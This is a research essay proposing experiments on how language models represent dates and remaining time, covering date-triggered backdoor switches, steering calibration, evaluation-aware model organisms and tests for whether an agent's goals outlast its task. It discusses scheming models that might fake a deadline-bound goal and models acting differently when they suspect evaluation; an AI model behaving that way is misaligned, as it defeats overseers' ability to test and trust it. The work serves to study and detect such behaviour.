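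The two explanations could both be partly right. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models that switch from English to French or German after a harmless three-word Latin phrase. They compared the phrase with invented ones of the same length and found that the models detect it within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers. They then ranked the attention heads by how much each contributes to the switch, and again for ordinary French or German text. Depending on the model and language, the two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. The models therefore seem to detect a fixed piece of text and then act on it partly through components they already use for language. Models that switch on the year might similarly detect "2024" as text and then act through components that handle dates.

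A model may also learn a different switch from the one its trainers intended. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be an evaluation. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original model had said looked like test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but was slightly less likely to appear on prompts where the original model had suspected someone was trying to test it (−0.09). So the symbol mostly tracks whether a question looks like an exam question. A model trained with "current year: 2024" might likewise have learned to respond to the phrase, the number or the date.

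### Three tests

Three tests could separate the explanations. The table shows what each predicts for a switch that turns on in 2024.

| Test | Example | If it reads the characters | If it reads an internal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year implied but not written | "The Paris Olympics open today" | Stays off | Turns on |
| Year mentioned but not current | The current year is 2023, and the task concerns a budget for 2024 | Turns on | Stays off |
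| Internal year changed, prompt left alone | The prompt gives 2023, and the experimenter changes the activations to 2024 | Stays off | Turns on |

The first test needs a check that the model has worked out the year. When van Adrichem and colleagues named events without their years, the models' verb tenses did not follow the events' dates. So if the switch stays off, the model might simply not have connected the Olympics with 2024. The experimenter could ask the model for the year in a separate run and keep only the prompts for which it answers correctly, though this would not prove that it worked out the year during the task. A model that reasons in writing could also write "2024" and trigger a switch that responds to the characters. The experimenter should have the model answer without written reasoning, or exclude runs in which the year appears in its reasoning.

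In the second test, a budget for 2024 would not trigger a switch that reads an internal date, but it also would not trigger one that needs the whole phrase "current year: 2024". To tell the two apart, some prompts should contain the exact phrase where it is plainly not true, such as a line on a screen in a play. Others should use 2024 as an ordinary quantity, because the direction that van Adrichem and colleagues found for years also responds to date-like numbers.

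The first two tests are more informative together. A switch might respond to whatever year the text is about, stated or implied. Such a switch would turn on for the Olympics, as one based on the current date would, but also for the budget. Only a switch that turns on for the implied year and stays off for the mentioned one appears to follow the current date.

The result of the third test depends on where the experimenter makes the change. In the OLMo 2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, a four-digit year is two tokens, so 2023 and 2024 differ only in the second. Changing that token's activation in an early layer amounts to rewriting the prompt, so it would trigger even a switch that responds to the characters of the year. A change made after the model has determined whether to switch would have no effect, which would wrongly suggest that the switch responds to the characters.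 The experimenter should therefore try a range of layers and later tokens, and try changing both the year the model states and the year its verb tenses imply.

The change must also affect other answers that depend on the date, such as the age of someone born in 1990. If the model writes insecure code but gives the same age as before, the experimenter has probably triggered the switch directly. A useful reverse test is to change the internal year to 2023 when the prompt gives 2024, which should turn off the switch if it reads an internal date.

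Testing the model on years other than the two used in training, 2023 and 2024, would help show what triggers the behaviour. If the trigger is the string "2024", the behaviour should not appear when the stated year is 2019 or 2031. If the trigger is "2024 or later", it should appear for 2031 but not 2019, and if the trigger is "any year except 2023", it should appear for both.

### Calibrating a steering method

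If a model's switch in behaviour is known to depend on its internal representation of the date, and steering doesn't change the behaviour, the steering must have failed. Steering the model from 2023 to 2024 should turn the switch on, so the experimenter can adjust the layer and strength until it does.

The third test risks circular reasoning because it uses steering to learn about the switch, while calibration uses the switch to learn about steering. If steering doesn't change the behaviour, the reason could be either the steering or the switch. The first two tests avoid this problem because they change only the text. An experimenter should run them first and calibrate only on a model whose switch turns on for an implied year and stays off for a year that is merely mentioned.

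Telling the model the year provides a standard for judging the steering. Let r₀ be how often the behaviour occurs when the prompt gives 2023, r₁ how often it occurs when the prompt gives 2024, and rₛ how often it occurs when the prompt gives 2023 and the experimenter steers towards 2024. The share of the prompt's effect that steering reproduces is

(rₛ − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀)

Donnelly and colleagues made this kind of comparison with evaluations instead of years. They either told the model it was being evaluated or steered it in that direction with a vector made from the original model. The table shows how often the § symbol appeared, with the share calculated from their results.

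| Prompts | Neither | Told | Steered | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 40.8% | 40% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 2.8% | 51.4% | 17.2% | 30% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 48% |
| EvalAwareBench (recognizing evaluations) | 11.7% | 70.8% | 56.4% | 76% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 62.6% | −3% |

This was the most effective vector the researchers found that did not harm the model's performance, yet its effect ranged from nothing to about three quarters of the effect of telling the model. A steering method calibrated on one kind of prompt may therefore be too weak for another. The symbol also rarely appeared in agent tasks (6.3% on one benchmark and 0.4% on another), even when the researchers told the model it was being evaluated. Before using a year switch to calibrate steering in an agent,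 researchers would have to confirm that the written year changes the model's behaviour in the same kind of task.

The wording of the statement used as the standard for steering also matters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the symbol appeared 99.7% of the time. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced this to 0.1%, but telling it that it was in deployment reduced it only to 98.3%. Steering towards deployment reduced it to 90.6%, a much smaller drop than the first statement produced but a larger one than the second. Experimenters should choose the wording before they see the steering results.

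The vector that steered best did no better than guessing as a probe. Donnelly and colleagues measured how often it scored a prompt that would produce the symbol higher than one that would not. Just before the model began its reasoning, the median across four sets of prompts was 48.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of their ten probes reached 66.1% at the same point. Choosing a steering vector by its accuracy as a probe would therefore have ruled out the most effective one.

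### Why one model is not enough

A steering method may pass this calibration too easily. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), training a model on a narrow behaviour shifts its activations even on unrelated text. The study averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations over the first few tokens of random web pages, then added it to the trained model's activations. With this addition, a model trained to love cats wrote about cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

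A trained-in year switch may be similarly easy to set off. Anthropic could predict almost perfectly when its models would switch, using a direction derived from the contrast between answering "no" and "yes" to "Are you a helpful AI?". The best of 1,000 random directions did nearly as well. Anthropic suggests the switch may be so prominent partly because of how it was trained in. Experimenters should therefore also steer with random vectors and with the average difference between the trained and original models. If these turn the switch on as often as the date vector does, the calibration is no evidence that the date vector changes the model's sense of the date.

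The result may also depend on which trained model the experimenter uses. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, compared 61 models trained to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how well steering and three other methods revealed the quirk varied widely with the type of training, the training data and the original model. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so repeating the same training with reordered data would not produce enough variety among models to test for this dependence.

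Szablewski and colleagues judged steering by whether another model could guess the quirk from the steered replies, not by whether steering turned a known behaviour on and off. Still, their results are a good reason to calibrate steering methods on several models trained in different ways. The trained behaviour can be harmless, such as adding a symbol to an answer. If a method cannot trigger a behaviour that was strongly and deliberately trained to depend on the model's internal date, it is unlikely to reveal how a goal acquired in ordinary training depends on the date. Even a method that passes this test may be too weak to reveal that dependence.

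## How would changing perceived time mid-task show whether a goal has a deadline?

An experimenter could make an agent act as if little time remained, then offer it a job that takes effort now but brings benefits only after the task ends. The agent should turn down the job if its goal expires with the task and accept it if its goal has no deadline. No one appears to have published this experiment, whether by changing the perceived date or the perceived time remaining. A steered agent could also refuse the job for several other reasons, so much of the design consists of checks to rule them out.

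### Origins and precedents

No single source appears to propose the whole experiment. In the closest proposal, *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith suggests training models on episodes of different lengths and testing how far into the future their concern extends, for example by seeing whether they give up some gold coins now for more later. He would start with models that don't yet understand they are in training, because they have no reason to hide their goals. His experiment would vary the training and the choices on offer, but not the model's sense of time.

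The idea of steering comes from *What is temporal awareness?*, a page about an open research project. It defines a model's "internal horizon" as the point past which the model gives no weight to the future. The project uses probes and steering to study this horizon and compare it with the one stated in the model's output. According to the project's summary, *Can we tell what an AI is thinking about time?*, steering works only about 60% of the time so far. *Large language models live in time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests experiments that change an episode's boundaries, pauses, memory or computation. Pauses could help show whether a model's limit is in calendar time or in steps, because they add calendar time without adding steps.

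The closest result on dates comes from Price, Panickssery and colleagues, who trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by news headlines about events after the end of the model's training data. Applying a steering vector for the model's internal representation of the date changed how often the backdoor activated. This suggests that steering a date can change behaviour that depends on it. But the vector may have changed when the model placed the event rather than the current date, since either change could make a headline seem to come from the future. The behaviour also depended on a date, not on the time left to finish a task.

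Researchers have also steered models' beliefs about whether they are being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to behave differently during evaluation, partly on documents that said it used Python type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) only when evaluated. Adding a vector to the model's activations suppressed its awareness of being evaluated, and it acted as if it were deployed. Donnelly and colleagues' evaluation vector also changed behaviour, though much less on some kinds of prompt than on others. Steering a model's view of its situation can therefore work, at least when training has tied a visible behaviour to that view.

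### A job that pays after the task ends

A shortage of time can make an agent hurry, cut corners or drop part of its work whether or not its goal has a deadline. To tell the two kinds of goal apart, the experiment must include an action the agent can take now whose result arrives after its time is up.

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit at each step by processing an invoice. It can instead spend the current step setting up an automatic job that delivers 5 units at step 9 (counting the current step as step 1), even if the agent has stopped by then. Here, the deadline-bound agent counts only the units that arrive before its task ends.

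| Steps the agent believes remain | Goal | Value of declining | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Deadline-bound | 5 | 4 | Declines |
| 5 | Timeless | 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Accepts |
| 10 | Deadline-bound | 10 | 9 + 5 = 14 | Accepts |
| 10 | Timeless | 10 | 9 + 5 = 14 | Accepts |

Only the deadline-bound agent changes its choice. More generally, let N be the number of steps the agent believes remain, and suppose the job takes one step and pays B units at step T. The gain from accepting is

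- B − 1 for a timeless goal
- B − 1 for a deadline-bound goal if T ≤ N
- −1 for a deadline-bound goal if T > N

The number of steps left, N, does not affect the timeless agent's gain, because the job always displaces exactly one step of ordinary work, so a shortage of time cannot explain a change in its choice. The deadline-bound agent should switch from accepting the job to declining it exactly when N drops below T, the step at which the job pays. If the job pays at step 9, the agent should accept with 9 steps left and decline with 8. If it pays at step 7, the agent should accept with 7 and decline with 6. A general tendency to hurry would be unlikely to follow the payment step this closely.

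The payment date also determines how strong the steering has to be. To lower an agent's estimate from 10 steps to below 9, steering must produce more than a fifth of the intended shift to 5. Under weaker steering, a deadline-bound agent would keep accepting and would look timeless. A payment close to the end of the task makes the test sensitive to small shifts, but an agent that miscounts and starts with an estimate of 8 will then decline before any steering.

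Some goals have a time limit unrelated to the end of the task. An agent that accepts the job in both conditions could have a timeless goal, or it could value results until the end of the month. An agent that declines in both could have a limit of three steps, or it could care only about what it is doing at the moment. Carlsmith's *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* gives the example of a model that wants its answer to be honest and is indifferent to anything the answer causes. This goal doesn't extend beyond the episode, although it has no time limit. Offering jobs whose results arrive at many different times would help locate a limit, if there is one.

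A timeless agent might also decline because it doubts that the payment will arrive. Carlsmith compares timeless goals to those of people who give the future less weight only because it is uncertain or outside their control. If the agent must give up 1 unit for a chance at 5, it should decline when it thinks the chance of payment is below 20%. The experimenter could make the payment credible by including earlier jobs in the agent's history that paid out after the agent that started them had stopped.

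### Running the experiment

The experiment would have six stages.

1. **Choose a task and a model.** The model needs public weights and must already respond to the remaining time when the text gives it. The experimenter can check this by stating the goal outright. Some instructions would say that only units received before the task ends count, and others that units count whenever they arrive. With 5 steps left, the model should decline the job under the first instruction and accept it under the second. With 10 left, it should accept under both. A model that cannot do this without steering is unsuitable.
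2. **Find the date and the remaining time in the activations.** The experimenter gives the model many versions of the same history that vary the date and the number of steps left independently, then looks for a subspace for each. The position in the text matters. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the direction for a time horizon was unstable across the prompt until the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. Over those same tokens, the horizon turned into a preference for the short-term or long-term option. An edit there might change the choice directly, so the experimenter should also try earlier tokens.
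3. **Confirm that the subspaces are causal.** Interchange interventions, with directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), can copy the remaining time from a prompt with 5 steps left into one with 10. The model's answers to other questions should change to match, such as whether a parcel that takes seven steps will arrive before the task ends.
4. **Run the agent to a fixed step and copy it.** If the limit is 30 steps, the experimenter could stop after step 20 and make several hundred copies of the agent with the same history.
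5. **Steer some copies and offer all of them the job.** One group is steered towards 5 remaining steps, another towards 15, and a third receives no steering. Further groups receive control vectors.
6. **Compare the groups' first choices.** Later choices are harder to interpret. Once a steered agent has written "five steps left", that sentence is part of its history and can influence it without any steering.

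Unsteered copies are essential because an agent's goal may change during a long task even without steering. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift, a gradual shift that may show only in subtle changes of behaviour. Comparing an agent at step 21 with the same agent at step 1 would mix drift with the effect of steering. Comparing steered and unsteered copies made at step 20 avoids this problem, because all the copies have drifted by the same amount at that point.

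Steering only the newest tokens may not be enough, because the model can still draw on earlier activations, which contain its old estimate of the time and the stated limit of 30 steps. If the edit has no effect, the experimenter could extend it to the tokens that state the limit and those that mark each completed step. The edits would have to be consistent with one another, as they were in the line-break experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

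Two more offers would make the results much easier to interpret. A near job pays 5 units at step 3, so both kinds of agent should accept it whether 5 or 10 steps remain. A bad job pays half a unit at step 3, so both should decline it. If a(late, 10) is the share of agents that accept the late job when steered to or left at 10 steps, and the other shares follow the same pattern, the effect of interest is

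[a(late, 10) − a(late, 5)] − [a(near, 10) − a(near, 5)]

The first difference minus the second is (1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1 for ideal deadline-bound agents and 0 for timeless agents. It is also 0 if steering makes agents refuse every extra job, because the two differences cancel. Subtracting the second difference roughly doubles the variance, so the experiment needs about twice as many runs per condition as a simple comparison.

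### Steering the date and the remaining time separately

The two edits should affect date-gated behaviour differently. Suppose each step takes a day, today is 28 December 2026, and the agent's access ends on 6 January 2027, leaving ten steps including today. The job pays on the ninth of these days, 5 January. A date-gated agent in this example has a timeless goal but takes on no new jobs from 1 January 2027.

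| What the steering changes | Deadline-bound | Timeless | Date-gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Remaining time falls to 5 steps, date stays at 28 December | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
| Date moves to 2 January, and the agent works out that 5 steps remain | Declines | Accepts | Declines |
| Date moves to 2 January, but the agent still estimates 10 steps | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |

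Steering only the date could therefore fail to distinguish a deadline from a date gate. Cutting the remaining time would distinguish them, because a date gate should not respond to that change. The experimenter could also move the end of the agent's access and its perceived date forward together. If access ended on 16 January instead, an agent with a deadline should accept again when steered to 2 January, while a date-gated agent should still decline. As a further check, the experimenter could run the whole task in June, when a five-day shift would no longer cross the gate.

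The offer "pays on the ninth day" works for this test because the payment date moves with the agent's sense of today. If the agent believes it is 2 January, the ninth day is 10 January, four days after the deadline. If the offer named 5 January instead, the payment would come before the 6 January deadline whatever date the agent believed it was, and a deadline-bound agent would have no reason to change its choice.

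The table assumes that the agent decides by counting steps. It might instead compare dates, noticing that 10 January comes after 6 January without working out how many steps are left. Steering the date would then change its choice, but steering the number of steps would not, so a deadline-bound agent would give the same results as a date-gated one. Ending the agent's access on 16 January instead would again tell them apart.

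The experimenter would also have to choose between changing the declarative and the associative current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues distinguished the two but studied only years, and a shift from 28 December 2026 to 2 January 2027 also requires the model to represent the day. The number of remaining steps is probably a better place to start, although nobody appears to have found a causal subspace for it yet.

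### Other reasons to refuse the job

A refusal after steering towards 5 steps is consistent with a goal that has a deadline, but it could have other causes. The table shows how agents should respond to three further offers under each possible cause.

| Cause of the refusal | Near job, steered to 5 steps | Late job, steered to 15 steps | Late job paying 500 units, steered to 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
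| Goal with a deadline | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |
| Increased impatience | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Urgency that rules out extra jobs | Declines | Accepts | Declines |
| Suspicion or confusion caused by the edit | Declines | Declines | Declines |

**Impatience.** Steering can change how much a model values later rewards, as Mráz and Shenk showed in Qwen3-32B. Ordinary impatience is too weak to explain a refusal in this task. Rios-Sialer and colleagues summarize how steeply models discount the future with a rate k, which was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. In the standard formula, a reward after t days has a weight of

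1 / (1 + kt)

At a discount rate of 0.005 per day, a payment eight days away keeps about 96% of its value, so 5 units are worth 4.8 now. The agent should decline the payment only if this weight falls below 20%, which would make the 5 units worth less than 1. A steering vector could push the weight that low, but an impatient agent would still accept a payment of 500 units unless the weight had fallen below 0.2%.

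A message that conveys urgency can have as much effect as a countdown, so a vector for "5 steps left" may mostly make the agent behave as it does under urgent prompts. To check this, the experimenter could build a separate urgency vector from prompts that differ in tone but give the same remaining time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) uses a similar pair of prompts for mathematics problems, identical except that one ends by urging the model to hurry. If the urgency vector reduces acceptance of the late job as much as the time vector does, and the two vectors affect acceptance of the near job equally, the result is not evidence of a deadline.

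Adding random vectors of the same size as the time vector would show whether any large push to the activations changes the choice. Fadnavis and colleagues compared their subspaces with at least 25 random ones of the same dimension. If the time vector reduced acceptance more than each of 25 random vectors did, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 26, or about 4%.

Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat, so it would be useful to add a second baseline of directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. Merzouk and colleagues trained such probes as a control for their probe of remaining length. The shuffled probes had errors of 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, close to the 70.2 from always guessing the median, while the real probe had an error of 34.5. The researchers did not steer with the shuffled probes, but an experimenter could. If those directions had an effect, it could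 not come from information about the remaining time.

A steered agent may refuse the late job because it can no longer do the arithmetic. To test for this, the experimenter should check that it still processes its invoices correctly, accepts the near job and declines the bad one. The experimenter should also swap the order of "accept" and "decline", since Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 tended to choose whichever option came first. Even an edit that leaves these skills intact could change the agent's confidence. In the same middle and upper layers of that model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read with about 95% accuracy how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far. The direction for reliability was at right angles to the one for time preference, so a precise edit might not affect it.

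After steering, the agent's history still implies that ten steps remain, which conflicts with the steered sense of time. The agent may notice the conflict and correct itself, which would hide the effect, or it may become confused. One prompt in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* gives a model misleading timestamps and a token count, then asks how long a dialogue lasted. A similar test without steering would show which cues the chosen model relies on. The experimenter should also remove clocks and step counters while the agent makes its choice. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko let agents keep their tools, so they did not treat the agents' reports about time as evidence of an unaided internal clock.

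An implausible date, such as 2150, might lead the model to suspect a test and treat the task as a simulation. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that models which recognize an evaluation may respond differently than they would in deployment. A shift of five days is much less suspicious than one of a century. Steering towards 15 steps remaining is a further check, because it conflicts with the text as much as steering towards 5 does but gives a deadline-bound agent no reason to decline.

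A model told that only units received by Friday count will decline a payment on Saturday out of obedience to its instructions. This shows that it understood the task, but not that it acquired a deadline in training. To study an acquired goal, the experimenter would have to tell the model when its access ends without saying when results stop counting. Even then, the model may reasonably assume that the operator will count the units when its access ends.

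Varying the length of training episodes, as Carlsmith proposes, could show whether a model's time limit comes from training or from how it reads its instructions. Researchers could train one copy of a model on 5-step episodes and another on 50-step episodes, then give both the same instructions and offers. If only the copy trained on short episodes declines payments after step 5, its limit comes from training. If both copies change their choice whenever the operator states a new counting rule, and otherwise behave alike, the limit probably comes from how they read the instructions.

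A scheming model would be harder to test because it might decline a payment that arrives after the task to make its goal look as if it had a deadline. Accepting the payment is therefore stronger evidence that the goal outlasts the task than refusing is that the goal ends with it. Carlsmith calls an input that tricks a schemer into revealing its goal a "trap". Steering the model's sense of time could do the same without adding a suspicious message to the text, though the model could still recognize the test from the unusual job offer.

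### When nothing changes

If a steered agent keeps accepting the late job, it may have a timeless goal, or the steering may have failed to change the agent's working estimate of the time. A vector taken from a probe like the one Fadnavis and colleagues tested might fail in this second way.

The agents given explicit goals in the first stage can help tell these possibilities apart. When the instructions say that only units received before the end count, steering towards 5 steps should make the agent decline. If the agent declines, the experimenter can apply the same edit, at the same layer and strength, to an agent whose goal is unknown. Otherwise the edit has failed, and the experimenter can't interpret a null result from any other agent. The experimenter can similarly check edits to the date using models trained to switch behaviour on a known date.

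The edit might work in one agent and fail in another, especially if training has changed how they represent time. The experimenter should therefore ask another copy of each steered agent how many steps remain and whether a parcel due in seven steps will arrive before the task ends. An agent with a timeless goal should answer that the parcel will be too late and still accept the job. If an agent gives the unsteered answer to both questions, its choice is not evidence about its goal.

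### Editing the clock instead

Much of this experiment is possible without steering. The experimenter could copy the agent at step 20 and change the limit in its instructions from 30 steps to 25, leaving the rest of the history the same. The agent would then have no sign that the limit had changed. Sending a new message, such as "you now have five steps left", would work less well because the agent might respond to the interruption itself or treat the message as pressure to finish.

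Editing the clock in the text works on models whose weights are secret, can set an exact number, and avoids the damage that large steering vectors can do. It also gives every part of the model the same information. If the model treats the clock as accurate, and the late job is the only reason the time would affect its choice, this edit is enough to show whether the goal has a deadline. Researchers should therefore try it before steering. If an agent's choice doesn't depend on a clock it treats as accurate, steering its internal sense of time is unlikely to reveal a deadline.

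Steering is most useful when a model discounts the time stated in the text or treats it as an instruction. Editing the activations might change a representation that a date in the prompt barely affects, such as the associative year in OLMo2-1B. Steering can also show whether a choice depends on the date or the time remaining, whereas changing a clock in the text can affect both at once. If reducing the represented time remaining changes the choice but shifting the represented date does not, the agent is probably counting steps.

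A third option is to insert a sentence into the model's own reasoning. Hua suggests this to test whether a Claude model attacked a target because it thought the situation was artificial. Researchers could insert "Wait, this looks like the real world" and see whether the attack stops, or steer the model towards the same belief. For a deadline, they could insert "I only have five steps left". An inserted sentence is easier to control than a steering vector, but the model might reject it after checking the history. Hua also warns that we have no reliable science for determining what a model believes, or even a clear account of what it means for a model to believe something. Researchers could therefore more easily establish that the edit changed the model's behaviour than that it changed the model's beliefs.

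In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues tested three ways of changing models' preferences in economic choices: rewording the decision, giving the model a persona, and adding steering vectors to its internal states. A time experiment could combine prompts and steering more closely by steering the model's sense of time against what the prompt says.

| Limit in the text | Steering | Deadline-bound agent | Timeless agent |
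|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps remain | None | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10 steps remain | Towards 5 | Declines | Accepts |
| 5 steps remain | None | Declines | Accepts |
| 5 steps remain | Towards 10 | Accepts | Accepts |

The result in the last row is the hardest to explain any other way. General damage could easily make an agent turn down a good job, but it would be unlikely to make the agent accept the late job while still declining the bad one. A vector that favours accepting would make the agent accept the bad job too. A vector that increases patience should also make the agent accept a payment at step 12, which an agent with a deadline and 10 steps left would refuse.

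If editing the clock changes the agent's choice but steering doesn't, steering probably didn't change the quantity the agent uses. If steering changes the choice but editing the clock doesn't, the agent may distrust the clock, or the vector may be acting directly on the decision. Asking the agent whether the parcel will arrive in time could distinguish these two cases. If the agent distrusts the clock, editing the clock shouldn't change its answer, and if the vector acts only on the job decision, steering shouldn't change it.
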